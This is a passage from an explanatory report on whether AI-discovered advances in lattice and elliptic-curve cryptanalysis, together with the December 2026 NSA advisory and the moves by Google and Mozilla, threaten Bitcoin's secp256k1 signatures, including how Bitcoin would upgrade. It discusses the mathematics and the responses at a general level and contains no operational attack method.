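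Quantum attacks are also hard to test because the machines that would run them don't exist, as Keegan Ryan, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, pointed out in The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. With HAWK, anyone could run the code and see whether it produced a working key. For the lattice papers, Anthropic instead put the main claims into Lean, according to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*. Lean, the language that reviewers had used to check the Riemann proof, can confirm that the mathematics is right, but not what a real machine would cost.

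### What Claude did not find

Anthropic said it had found no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. It did not say how extensively the models had searched, which makes the significance of these failures harder to judge.

Others have done slightly better with ordinary computers. IT-Administrator notes recent classical attacks on structured lattices that build on OpenAI's October refutation of the exponential time hypothesis. Their running time is slightly subexponential, meaning it grows a little more slowly than an exponential. That alone doesn't make them practical, and the group treated them as separate from Anthropic's work.

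The other three papers increased Anthropic's confidence in unstructured lattices. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, they show how solving one lattice problem can help solve another, and they refine estimates of how well existing attacks work. Links between problems can reassure defenders, because if breaking a cipher would also solve a problem that many people have failed to solve, their failures are evidence that the cipher is hard to break.

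Bitcoin's signatures don't use lattices, so the papers affect at most the schemes that might replace them. Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption* states that the attack cannot be used to derive a Bitcoin private key or forge a signature. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had an advance copy, said publicly before the release that he did not believe it affected Bitcoin, and later asked why Anthropic had left such reassurances to people like him. A quantum computer able to run this attack could use Shor's algorithm to break elliptic-curve cryptography long before the attack finished.

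### Whether attacks make cryptography stronger

Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, welcomed Anthropic's work. He told NPR that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to try to break cryptography, because nothing else would make anyone trust it more. Anthropic takes the same view and describes its July results as cryptography research working as intended. In one precedent from 2022, human researchers broke SIKE, another NIST candidate, with an attack that took about an hour on a laptop. The attack did no harm because SIKE was not yet a standard.

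The argument is strongest for systems that nobody depends on yet. HAWK's designers could withdraw it the day after Anthropic's announcement without anyone losing money. Bitcoin's signatures have been in use since 2009, and if someone published an attack on them, thieves would learn of it at the same time as developers.

None of the results described here concerns secp256k1. The lack of such results is weak evidence that the curve is safe, because laboratories choose their targets and mostly publish successes. They may have tested their models on the curve without success, or never tested them on it. A laboratory could also have found a weakness and kept it secret, a possibility that OpenAI and Anthropic's joint statement in December made harder to dismiss.

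## What is publicly known about solving the elliptic curve problem

Neal Koblitz and Victor Miller independently proposed elliptic curves for cryptography in 1985. For the next four decades, nobody published a general attack on curves of Bitcoin's type that was better than exponential. In October 2026, researchers in Bochum, Germany, published one. Their algorithm is faster than the older methods once keys are long enough, but nobody has shown that 256 bits is long enough.

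### Attacks since 1985

The fastest general method anyone has used on real curves is the rho method, which John Pollard published in 1978. It moves between points on the curve in a seemingly random way and records how it built each point from G and the public key Q. When it reaches the same point by two different routes, comparing the two records reveals the private key. Such repeats come sooner than one might expect, for the same reason that 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday. On Bitcoin's curve the method needs about 2^128 steps. Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, judged that attacks on P-256 and several other systems had stabilised enough to support estimates of that size.

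The structure that speeds up computation on Bitcoin's curve also helps an attacker slightly, because the rho method can treat small groups of related points as one. This reduces the curve's 128-bit security by less than one bit.

Some curves are far weaker. If the number of points on a curve is a product of small primes, an attacker can solve an easy problem for each prime and combine the answers. In the late 1990s several mathematicians, among them Igor Semaev, found a polynomial-time attack on curves whose number of points equals p, the prime modulus used in the curve's arithmetic. Neither attack works on Bitcoin's curve, because its number of points is a prime other than p. Standards exclude curves with these weaknesses, as well as curves on which the Weil pairing makes the problem easy.

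Researchers made more headway with curves over extension fields, where each coordinate is a list of smaller numbers and an attacker can split one hard equation into several easier ones. Bitcoin's curve is over a prime field, where each coordinate is a single remainder and doesn't split up this way. Diem proved in *On the discrete logarithm problem in elliptic curves* (2011) that attacks on certain families of extension-field curves take subexponential time, which grows more slowly than any exponential. Semaev proposed a subexponential attack on binary curves in *New algorithm for the discrete logarithm problem on elliptic curves* (2015). Binary curves are a type of extension-field curve that US government standards also recommended. For a field with 2^n elements, he estimated the running time as 2^(c√(n ln n)), with c about 1.69, and calculated that the attack would beat Pollard's method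 on several of the recommended curves.

Semaev's estimate depended on an assumption about how hard certain systems of equations are to solve, which he supported with experiments but did not prove. Other specialists did not think the binary curves were in danger. In 2016, a group adapted attacks of this kind to prime fields and found them practical only for small keys.

### The largest keys solved in public

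In 1997 Certicom, the company behind the standard that defines Bitcoin's curve, offered prizes for solving the logarithm problem on curves of increasing size. Volunteers and academic teams have set most of the public records since then.

| Date | Unknown bits | Type of curve | Equipment and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2002 | 109 | prime field, from Certicom's challenge | about 10,000 computers, 549 days |
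| July 2009 | 112 | prime field | over 200 PlayStation 3 consoles, about six months |
| December 2016 | about 117 | binary | up to 576 programmable chips, about six months |
| June 2020 | 114 | Bitcoin's own, with a shortened key | 256 graphics chips, 13 days |
| September 2024 | 129 | Bitcoin's own, with a shortened key | graphics chips |

The two keys on Bitcoin's own curve came from a puzzle that someone anonymously created in 2015 by locking bitcoin to 256 keys of increasing length. Whoever finds a key can take its coins. Two years later the creator cut the puzzle to 160 keys by moving the coins from the longest keys to shorter ones. Solvers know how long each key is, so they only have to search a small part of the full range.

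The key solved in 2024 had 129 unknown bits, about half as many as an ordinary Bitcoin key, and took roughly 2^65 steps. The work doubles with every two extra bits, so an ordinary key would take 2^63 times as many steps, or about nine billion billion times as many. All five records used versions of Pollard's methods, so they reflect better hardware and software more than new mathematics. Quantum computers were much further behind. In April 2026, their largest public result was a 15-bit key, according to Project Eleven (2026).

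AI developers have also had an open invitation to try to solve the problem. *The Elliptic-Curve Discrete Logarithm Problem (ECDLP)*, from the research group Epoch AI, describes it as a test of AI models. Epoch AI classes a solution as a major advance.

### The exponential time hypothesis

The Bochum algorithm grew out of a result about a different problem, 3-SAT. In an everyday version of 3-SAT, a host draws up a guest list under conditions such as "Ann comes, or Ben comes, or Carl stays away". At least one of the three options in each condition must hold. With n possible guests there are 2^n possible lists, and the problem is to determine whether any list meets every condition.

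Around 2000, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT must take exponential time in the worst case. Formally, it states that for some constant c greater than zero, no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT puzzle with n variables in fewer than about 2^(cn) steps. Researchers relied on it in hundreds of papers to argue that other problems were hard too.

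The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions* described the hypothesis as the claim that one has to try nearly every combination, but the hypothesis was weaker than that. Researchers already had algorithms that take about 1.31^n steps, which for 100 guests is around 500 billion instead of 2^100. Under the hypothesis, the 1.31 could still be reduced, but not arbitrarily close to 1.

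OpenAI published a refutation of the hypothesis on 26 October, and Anthropic followed less than six hours later, according to Kanno's timeline. Both companies' models found algorithms whose running time eventually drops below every exponential, and both companies released proofs in Lean, the proof-checking language. Root.cz reported that OpenAI's Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound than its paper, but still enough to refute the hypothesis. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT began organising an independent review. Williams had long doubted the hypothesis and felt vindicated, while Impagliazzo would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain the reasoning.

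The new algorithms save very little time. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) points out that they do not reduce the exponent by a fixed power. An algorithm that took 2^(n^0.99) steps would do that. It would also refute a weaker version of the hypothesis, which, as *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)* (2026) notes, no one has yet refuted.

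*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) estimates how large a problem has to be before Anthropic's algorithm beats the older ones. Even after some improvements, the estimate for general 3-SAT was 2^(8.6 × 10^9) variables, a number that would take about a gigabyte to write in binary.

### From 3-SAT to curves

A faster algorithm for 3-SAT does not automatically give a faster attack on elliptic curves. Translating the search for a private key into 3-SAT produces a problem with far more variables than the key has bits, which outweighs such a small speedup. Applying the idea to elliptic curves took separate papers.

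Akshima, Eike Kiltz and colleagues in Bochum produced one within days, in a version dated 29 October. Their algorithm runs on ordinary computers. For a curve over a prime field of b bits, Root.cz gives its expected running time as

2^(O(b/(log b)^(1/4)))

where the O stands for a constant factor that the formula leaves out. The time is "expected" because the algorithm makes random choices and can be lucky or unlucky. It relies on OpenAI's way of counting the solutions to a puzzle. By 1 November another researcher, Kaarelson, had obtained a subexponential algorithm from Anthropic's counting method.

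On 24 November Shuchang Liu, Bingsheng Zhang and Kui Ren of Zhejiang University posted *A Deterministic Subexponential-time Algorithm for the Discrete Logarithm Problem*. A deterministic algorithm makes no random choices. This matters to theorists, but a method that worked most of the time would serve a thief just as well. The paper assumes a construction by OpenAI that, according to Root.cz, nobody has yet described publicly. It does not assume the generalised Riemann hypothesis or any unproven claim about how often numbers split into small primes.

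Liu, Zhang and Ren say that Lean has verified every theorem in their paper. Kanno looked for a public proof covering all of them but could not confirm the claim. Even a complete check would show only that their result follows from the assumed construction.

These algorithms apply to curves over prime fields in general, so Bitcoin's curve gets no protection from the differences between secp256k1 and P-256.

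### Why 256-bit keys can survive a faster algorithm

One subexponential algorithm is enough to disprove the long-held belief that none exists, even if it is useful only for very large keys.

Pollard's method takes about 2^(b/2) steps for a key of b bits. The Bochum formula gives a smaller number only when (log b)^(1/4) is more than twice the missing constant. For this fourth root to double from its value at 256 bits, the key would have to be 2^128 bits long, far too long for any computer to store. If the constant were 5, a number chosen for illustration, the formula would give fewer steps than Pollard's method only for keys longer than 2^10,000 bits.

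The formula is an upper limit, so the algorithm may do better. But neither the Bochum paper nor the Zhejiang paper gives a concrete estimate of the computation needed for a 256-bit curve, and nobody has publicly used either method to recover a private key.

The methods in these papers and the attacks on RSA are both called "subexponential", but longer keys slow them by very different amounts. When an RSA key doubles from 1,024 to 2,048 bits, the exponent in the running time of the number field sieve grows by only about a third. When a curve key doubles from 256 to 512 bits, the exponent in the Bochum formula grows by 94%, compared with 100% for Pollard's method. Longer curve keys would therefore still add security almost as quickly as before. Drake fears that elliptic curves might weaken as RSA did, but that would take a much stronger result than this one.

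Kanno calculated how the Zhejiang method would perform against P-256 and published the result on 30 November, two days before the US agencies' warning. One step of the method tries every combination, and that step alone would take far more computation than the whole of Pollard's method. He did not rule out a fast version of the approach, since another way of doing the counting might be quicker. Neither his analysis nor the paper covers that possibility.

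Charles Guillemet, Ledger's former technology chief, and Adam Back of Blockstream reached a similar view in late November. *Yapay zeka Bitcoin'i kırabilir mi?* reported that they saw no practical shortcut against Bitcoin's 256-bit keys, and that Guillemet said people were still examining the OpenAI construction. Kanno's analysis is better evidence because other cryptographers can check it against the paper, while the article gives the two men's opinions without their reasoning.

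There is already some evidence of how quickly people can improve algorithms like these. By the end of October, after a few days' work, Majdoddin had reduced the size at which Anthropic's method becomes worthwhile for one special kind of 3-SAT puzzle from 2^33,858 conditions to about 2^420, which is still more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Majdoddin also estimated that no algorithm in a broad class resembling Anthropic's could help with general 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 variables. Nobody has published a similar limit for the curve algorithms.

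In December, Root.cz suggested that the curve papers might explain the official distrust of P-256, but thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* attributes the warnings to unpublished discoveries.

### Whether K33 considered the papers

K33's analysts could have read all of this work except Kanno's article before they published their note on 27 November. The Bochum paper had been out for about four weeks and the Zhejiang paper for three days. The passages that journalists quoted or paraphrased from the note mention neither paper. The Block's *Cryptographer says forthcoming Anthropic result does not appear to affect Bitcoin* (2026) summarised the note's treatment of the Riemann proof and of P versus NP, but did not mention elliptic curves. *Yapay zeka Bitcoin'i kırabilir mi?* describes the Zhejiang paper, but as a development separate from the note.

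K33's phrase "recent mathematical breakthroughs" could include the elliptic curve papers, so the analysts may have considered them. If they didn't, they discussed a theorem that has no bearing on Bitcoin's signatures and missed the published research closest to the problem that secures those signatures.

The papers don't contradict K33's conclusion, because nothing in them shows that anyone can compute a Bitcoin private key. But without them, the note's discussion of P versus NP would be out of date. K33 warned that someone might still find a faster algorithm for Bitcoin's particular problem even if P does not equal NP, and the Bochum team had already published one for sufficiently long keys.

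## The undisclosed weaknesses announced in December 2026

K33's analysts could judge only what researchers had published by 27 November. Over the next eight days, the US government and the two leading AI laboratories disclosed that there were also unpublished results, some of which weakened cryptography in everyday use. They didn't say which systems were affected. Most of what people have since written about Bitcoin's safety is based on attempts to work this out from hints, so it matters whether a claim comes from an official, an unnamed source or an expert's inference.

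### The official statements

On Wednesday 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It had long cited quantum computers as the reason, but now added that AI companies had privately reported discoveries about systems in use. It called the two dangers together a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) quotes the notice and the accompanying technical advisory. The NSA told operators to list everywhere they use cryptography and, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, to isolate and monitor anything they could not fix immediately.

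The same day, the NSA issued a calmer statement with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* notes that the agencies made their assessment with the companies involved. The agencies also expected criminals and foreign adversaries to get AI with similar abilities.

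That evening Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government's advice. ITWeb reproduces their statement, which contains nothing about what anyone had found. On Saturday 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that they had made the discoveries.

| Statement | How urgent | Which cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| NSA, 2 December | "immediately accelerate the transition" | "some cryptographic systems currently in use" |
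| NSA, CISA and National Cyber Director, 2 December | not "an immediate and widespread threat" | some of the cryptography in use, unnamed |
| Eight technology companies, 2 December | migrate "as soon as possible" | none specified |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 5 December | not "an immediate threat to the public" | "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" |

None of the four names Bitcoin or its curve, secp256k1.

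The reassurances are narrower than they sound. The agencies denied only that the threat was both immediate and widespread, so their statement allows for an attack that only a few governments could afford today, or one that anybody could run in five years. OpenAI and Anthropic denied any immediate threat, but only to "the public". An attack too expensive to use on ordinary people could still be worth running against one address that holds a large amount of bitcoin.

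The two companies said their researchers had found the weaknesses separately, "in recent months", while testing unreleased models. They also said the flaws are in the mathematics, so correcting a programming error won't remove them, and are unrelated to the lattice papers that Anthropic published on 30 November.

The companies are withholding the exact dates, but "recent months" suggests they knew of at least some weaknesses when K33 wrote its note. The note's sentence about public breakthroughs is still accurate, but the published record was missing important information.

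### What unnamed sources told reporters

NBC News gave the most specific account. According to HeadTopics' *NSA warns AI discoveries threaten encryption, urges shift to post-quantum cryptography*, a person familiar with the matter told NBC that unreleased research had sharply shortened the timeline for attackers to break P-256, a curve that many web certificates use, and Curve25519, a 255-bit curve that protects messaging apps and many secure connections. NBC also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had found the flaws and that RSA was unaffected.

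A "shortened timeline" could mean that computing a private key now takes less work, or that someone will be able to do it sooner. The report gives no figure for either.

The Financial Times also named the two companies. *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) cites the newspaper for the finding that RSA was unaffected. A US official told the Wall Street Journal that the NSA's warning did not concern Anthropic's lattice papers (Hindustan Times, *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*).

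UA.News' *Chrome припинить довіру до частини HTTPS-сертифікатів 15 березня* reports that the security writer Bruce Schneier also cited a source he considered reliable, who had told him of a possible break of P-256, though its nature and real extent remained unclear.

These reports deserve some weight because the companies confirmed on 5 December what the unnamed sources had said about who made the discoveries, and that the lattice papers were a separate matter. Nobody has confirmed what the sources said about particular curves. Schneier and the reporters may have spoken to the same few people, in which case their accounts are not independent. None of the accounts mentions secp256k1.

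Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, said under his own name that he had been briefed and that it was "a big deal". Reporters completed his advice to "assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography" in different ways. HeadTopics took him to mean that all of it was affected, and The Block that all of it needed attention.

If HeadTopics is right, Prince contradicted NBC's source about RSA. He later wrote that the best advice was to follow the NSA's guidance, which fits better with The Block's version. Organisations that move to post-quantum cryptography have to replace both RSA and elliptic curves, whichever of them AI has weakened.

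### The curves missing from the NSA's list

Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography libraries of the programming language Go, published an influential interpretation of the NSA's advisory on the day it came out. He concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", and said he had reached this conclusion by reading between the lines.

His main evidence is the list of examples the NSA gave when it told operators to look especially for systems it has not approved. The list includes all elliptic curves "other than P-384 or P-521", the signature family EdDSA, pairing-based cryptography and two kinds of obsolete system. P-384 and P-521 are larger curves from the same family as P-256, with 384 and 521 bits.

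Valsorda noticed that P-256 is on the wrong side of this line. So is Ed25519, the most common EdDSA scheme, which uses Curve25519. Pairing-based systems mostly use groups of about 256 bits too. The examples don't include RSA. Elsewhere in the advisory, the NSA recommends either 3,072-bit RSA or P-384 for new root keys, on which a system's other keys depend, and it even tolerates 2,048-bit RSA in some old systems.

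Valsorda also saw a sign of haste in the NSA's new position on hybrid key exchange, in which two computers combine an older method with a post-quantum one so that an attacker has to break both. The NSA had previously opposed hybrids but now allowed them, and he thought this was because a widely available one could be switched on quickly.

He also argued that the attack was probably classical. A better quantum algorithm would hardly be a significant threat while nobody has a machine to run it, and the agencies had not mentioned any leap in quantum hardware. None of the discoverers has confirmed that the attack is classical. If it is quantum, an attacker would still have to wait for the hardware.

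The list is weaker evidence than it appears, because the NSA drew it up before December. Wang recounts that the agency dropped P-256 from its approved algorithms in 2015, when it published the list now known as CNSA 1.0. That list requires elliptic curves to offer 192 bits of security but accepts RSA with 128. The NSA never approved secp256k1 either, so Bitcoin's signatures would fall outside the list even if no one had found a new weakness. Curve size doesn't fully explain the examples, because EdDSA also includes Ed448, which uses a larger curve than P-384.

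In *What do we do with keys?* (2026), Matthew Garrett, a security developer who stressed that he is not a cryptographer, looked for an innocent explanation. NIST rates P-256 at 128 bits of security and 2,048-bit RSA at 112, so he asked why the NSA would tolerate the weaker RSA keys in old systems but make no such exception for P-256.

Old equipment may need the exception only for RSA. If everything that can use P-256 can also use P-384, the NSA has no reason to keep the smaller curve. Garrett himself mentions a possible counterexample. Until recently, most of the security chips found in many computers could use only P-256 or 2,048-bit RSA. But those chips can fall back on RSA, so they don't need an exception for P-256 either. The list could therefore have an innocent explanation, so it doesn't prove on its own that P-256 has become weaker than 2,048-bit RSA.

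Wang goes much further and suspects that the NSA has known of a practical attack on 256-bit curves since 2015, and that AI rediscovered it. According to Wang, Alfred Menezes, one of the mathematicians who used pairings to attack certain curves in the 1990s, shares this suspicion. Such an attack would explain why the agency removed P-256 while bringing back RSA, which is no safer against quantum computers. The NSA said it did this because older systems would be around for longer than it had planned. That is an ordinary reason, and nobody has published evidence of a secret attack.

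### Google and Mozilla abandon P-256

Browser makers acted the next day, and their decisions are harder to dismiss. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate that links the site to its public key and that a certification authority has signed with its own private key. A thief who computed a site's private key could impersonate that site, and one who computed an authority's private key could impersonate any site on the web.

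On 3 December 2026, Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* that Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027. After that, visitors to a site whose certificate depends on such a key will see a full-page warning. Chrome will still accept sites' own P-256 keys, though Google strongly encourages sites to replace them.

This will disrupt a large part of the web. Infobae's *Google Chrome dejará de confiar en estos sitios web* (2026) cites an analysis that counted 629.3 million new certificates in November. Certificate authorities had signed 173.2 million of them, or 27.5%, directly with P-256 keys. Google's certificate authority is also affected and has made RSA its default until further notice.

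Google's decision is better evidence of a real problem with P-256 than the wording of the NSA's advisory, because a company doesn't usually impose that much work on its customers and itself just to tidy up a list. Root.cz's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* notes that NIST had already planned to class P-256 as outdated after 2030, so Google also moved years ahead of that schedule.

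Garrett pointed out that Chrome will continue to trust authorities that use 2,048-bit RSA, which is weaker than P-256 on NIST's scale. He took this as a sign that P-256 is now the weaker of the two. But Google did not claim that anyone has a practical attack on P-256, and it gave authorities more than three months to replace their keys. That would be strange if Google believed criminals could already compute those keys.

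Mozilla, which makes the browser Firefox, was more open about its reasoning. Its *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* says that nobody had told the company what the discoveries were. Mozilla's engineers understood that there had been a substantial classical advance against at least one widely used system. They assumed that well-resourced governments might now be able to break that system, which would be an "immediate but narrow threat" to high-value targets.

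Firefox will prefer P-384 to both P-256 and Curve25519 when it connects to a site that lacks post-quantum protection. Mozilla is also looking for ways to stop relying on P-256 certificates but has set no date. Mozilla worked from the same public clues as Valsorda, so its decision shows that another competent team found his reading plausible, but it isn't independent evidence that he was right.

### What Back and Kobeissi think

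Adam Back of Blockstream objected that the NSA's advisory did not show that anyone had broken 256-bit elliptic curves, and pointed to the agencies' statement that there was no immediate and widespread threat. He is right about the advisory. Constantin (2026), in *Prince*, also found no claim in it that anyone had broken an algorithm, and reported that the NSA had not confirmed Valsorda's reading. But the agencies' statement is consistent with an attack that needs a lot of resources or is still improving, so it does not show that the curves are as strong as before.

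Nadim Kobeissi, who runs the cryptography consultancy Symbolic Software, told The Block that the advisory strengthened the case for a faster migration "but does not justify panic", and his firm found no evidence of a practical break in RSA or elliptic curves. But he told Bloomberg that there seemed to be "some kind of significant practical capability" against today's cryptography, though not necessarily one that could break it outright. *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026) quotes him as saying that P-256 probably belonged to a larger family of curves that the discoveries had "partially weakened".

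Kobeissi and Valsorda disagree less than they appear to, and mainly about how much danger there is in the near term. Valsorda's phrase "broken or significantly weaker" includes a partial weakening, and a cryptographer can call a curve broken long before anyone can practically use the break to steal.

Kobeissi told Bloomberg that if officials had seen an immediate danger to digital currencies, they would have handled the announcement differently, because the NSA would have wanted to prevent a financial crisis. This assumes that the agency had a better option. No company can quietly repair Bitcoin for everyone, and a private warning to exchanges could easily have leaked, so an agency that feared for bitcoin might well have published a general warning that didn't name it.

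What other informed people did is more useful evidence:

- Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said people need not worry about their bank accounts.
- The British centre and the NSA both left their 2030 deadlines for migration unchanged.
- Cloudflare, whose chief executive had been briefed, moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027 and aims to finish most critical systems by the end of March.
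- OpenAI and Anthropic, which know exactly what they found, brought their own migrations forward by several years to the first half of 2027.

The organisations known to have inside information are hurrying, but their deadlines are months away. They apparently consider the problem serious but don't expect to lose their keys within days. None of them had to decide how long a bitcoin owner could safely wait.

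### From P-256 to Bitcoin's curve

If the unnamed sources are right and P-256 is weaker than people thought, secp256k1 may be weaker too. That depends on the cause of the weakness, which the laboratories are keeping secret.

Pollard's method takes about as many steps on P-256 as on secp256k1. But P-256 has random-looking constants and secp256k1 has a special structure, so an attack could work on only one of the two curves.

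NBC's report about Curve25519 makes it less likely that the problem is specific to P-256. Daniel Bernstein designed Curve25519 separately, with a different prime and a different kind of equation. A single weakness that affected both curves could not depend on P-256's constants, and there would be no obvious reason for Bitcoin's curve, secp256k1, to be unaffected. Garrett reasoned similarly, writing that if Ed25519 turns out to be affected, it is "probably a reasonable assumption" that secp256k1 is too.

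The argument has two uncertain steps. It depends on a report that relies on an unnamed person, and it assumes that P-256 and Curve25519 have the same weakness. OpenAI and Anthropic worked separately and wrote of "weaknesses" in the plural, so the two curves could have different flaws, neither of which is present in secp256k1.

The official acceptance of P-384 is another clue. It comes from the same family as P-256 and differs mainly in size. If P-256 is weak and P-384 is not, size probably matters more than the details of the design, and Bitcoin's curve is the same size as P-256. Valsorda warned that even P-384 could only be a stopgap because attacks get better. The published algorithm from Bochum also applies to curves like these, but the paper doesn't estimate how much work it would take to break 256-bit keys, so it can't show whether Bitcoin is at risk.

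On 3 December Elon Musk wrote that bitcoin was safe "for now", which reassured many owners. According to The Block, he was replying to a post in which Grok, the chatbot of his company xAI, told a user that secp256k1 faced no immediate threat from recent AI breakthroughs. Earlier that day he had written that older cryptographic protocols were "no longer secure". He gave no evidence for either remark.

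Nobody known to have seen the findings has said publicly whether they apply to secp256k1. Prince came closest, but his advice covered every elliptic curve and RSA, so it is too broad to settle the question. Bitcoin owners have more reason to worry than they did on 27 November, mostly because of a plausible chain of inference from a different curve to secp256k1.

### Who should be told

Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin thought the laboratories should have published their results as open science. He complained that their approach was turning cryptography into "a toxic social game" in which people tried to work their way up "the leak chain". On the evening of 2 December, only a few insiders knew which systems were weak, and others were trying to work it out from the wording of a government list.

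BitGo, which stores digital currencies for institutions, and the Bitcoin Security Consortium both requested briefings. None of the eight signatories of the 2 December statement was a company whose main business is digital currency.

Their requests show why the usual way of handling security flaws works badly for Bitcoin. A researcher who finds a flaw in a phone normally tells the manufacturer, waits for a repair and then publishes, but Bitcoin has no manufacturer. BitGo could use a private warning to protect its customers' coins, but it could not change everyone else's signatures. People who hold their own keys would hear about the flaw only if the news leaked, and then thieves would hear about it too.

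A bigger problem with full publication is that it would immediately give thieves any practical method of attack. Buterin's complaint is stronger if he wants the laboratories to disclose less than the method, such as which curves are affected and roughly how much work an attack takes. Those details would let people judge their own risk, though they would also show other researchers where to look.

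OpenAI and Anthropic chose to disclose very little about the weaknesses. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and added safeguards to stop the models from helping people develop new attacks. They also wrote that American laboratories were not the only ones doing research, which is a reason to doubt that the weaknesses can stay secret. If two companies found such weaknesses separately within months, a third could do the same and might not tell anybody.

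AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. HeadTopics adds that any further work was to be limited to small teams in close contact with the agency. The NSA did not immediately answer AFP's questions about the request.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on cryptography, defended the research that week. The two companies cited her argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. AFP attributed the argument to the companies themselves and took it as a sign that they were still running tests. Goldwasser's argument supports continuing to look for weaknesses but doesn't settle who should be told about them, so someone could agree with her and still side with Buterin.

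The silence also made it easier to spread false stories. On 4 December the investor Martin Shkreli claimed there was a proof of P = BQP, according to thezvi, who called it trolling. Such a proof would mean that ordinary computers could efficiently do anything that quantum computers can, including finding Bitcoin's private keys. OpenAI's Mark Chen flatly denied the claim. Outsiders had little chance of checking, because a real discovery would also have been kept secret.

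Elliot Glazer had already criticised Anthropic for causing unnecessary panic by holding back its lattice papers for weeks. Their publication soon showed that the results endangered nobody. The same complaint is harder to make about the December findings, because only the people who have seen them know how dangerous they are.

### The fall in bitcoin's price

Bitcoin fell as much as 14% on Thursday 3 December, to below $51,000, its lowest price since August 2024. It then recovered slightly to $52,670, according to HeadTopics' *Bitcoin Falls to $52,670 After US Security Agencies Urge Encryption Upgrades*. By Friday morning it was trading near $50,000.

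The warnings clearly set off the fall. On the first day, The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quoted several investors who called for an urgent response. One of them, Nic Carter, thought the NSA might be reacting to Anthropic's lattice paper or to a classical advance on factoring or logarithms. The companies ruled out the lattice paper three days later, but traders had to act before then.

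Bitcoin had already lost about a quarter of its value in November and was far below its October 2025 record of more than $126,000. ITWeb cites the data firm Trading Economics, which also blamed the market's weakness on a $6.3 billion theft from the exchange Binance in October, uncertainty about US regulation and the prospect of tighter monetary policy.

Bitcoin's price is poor evidence of whether its cryptography can be broken, because most people who sold on 3 December had read the same vague statements as everyone else. An investor who thought a break very unlikely could still sell because they expected others to panic. Shares in Strategy, which holds a large amount of bitcoin, fell 15.5% in the same sell-off, while Cloudflare's rose 13.3%. Investors were betting on who would lose and who would be paid to replace old cryptography, and they could do that without knowing whether anyone can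 compute a private key on secp256k1.

A falling price can also feed rumours of a break, as it did in mid-November.

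## How long Bitcoin would need to replace its signatures

K33 judged in November that AI could not yet break Bitcoin, because nobody had shown a way to compute its private keys. How reassuring that is for owners depends on how long it would take to replace Bitcoin's signatures. Under current plans, the full replacement would continue into the 2030s, although developers could speed up parts of it in an emergency.

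### How Bitcoin changes its rules

No company or committee can order a change to Bitcoin. Anyone can write a Bitcoin Improvement Proposal (BIP). Volunteer editors number the serious ones and add them to a public collection, but this doesn't mean anyone has agreed to them. Developers write the code, and the people who run nodes, the computers that check every payment, decide whether to install it. If they disagree, the ledger can split into two, each with its own coin.

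To avoid a split, developers usually make changes through a soft fork, which only tightens the rules. Old nodes still accept every payment that new nodes accept, so everyone stays on one ledger. Developers can add a new signature scheme this way because old nodes treat a coin locked with an unfamiliar scheme as one anyone may spend. Only upgraded nodes check the signature, so most miners have to enforce the new rule before anyone can safely rely on it.

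Bitcoin's most recent major upgrade, Taproot, took nearly four years from proposal to activation, even though hardly anyone opposed it. The developer Gregory Maxwell proposed it in January 2018. Its specifications received BIP numbers two years later, and the code went into Bitcoin's main software in October 2020. Developers then argued for months about how to activate it, and settled on a trial in which 90% of the blocks in a two-week period had to signal support. Miners reached that level in June 2021, and the rules took effect in November. The Macedonian news site Denar gives a shorter figure of three years for the whole process.

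Bitcoin has changed much faster in a crisis. In August 2010 someone exploited a bug to create 184 billion bitcoin, and Satoshi Nakamoto published a fix within hours. But Bitcoin had few users then, the fix was small, and nobody had to move any coins. New signatures would require new code in every wallet and at least one payment from every owner. Nick calculates in *OP_CHECKSHRINCS* that Bitcoin can carry about 6.5 payments a second if they all use Schnorr signatures and spend an average of 2.27 old outputs each. Bitcoin had more than 150 million unspent outputs in 2025. Moving that many at Nick's rate would take about four months, even if nobody made any other payments.

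### BIP-360 and a new kind of address

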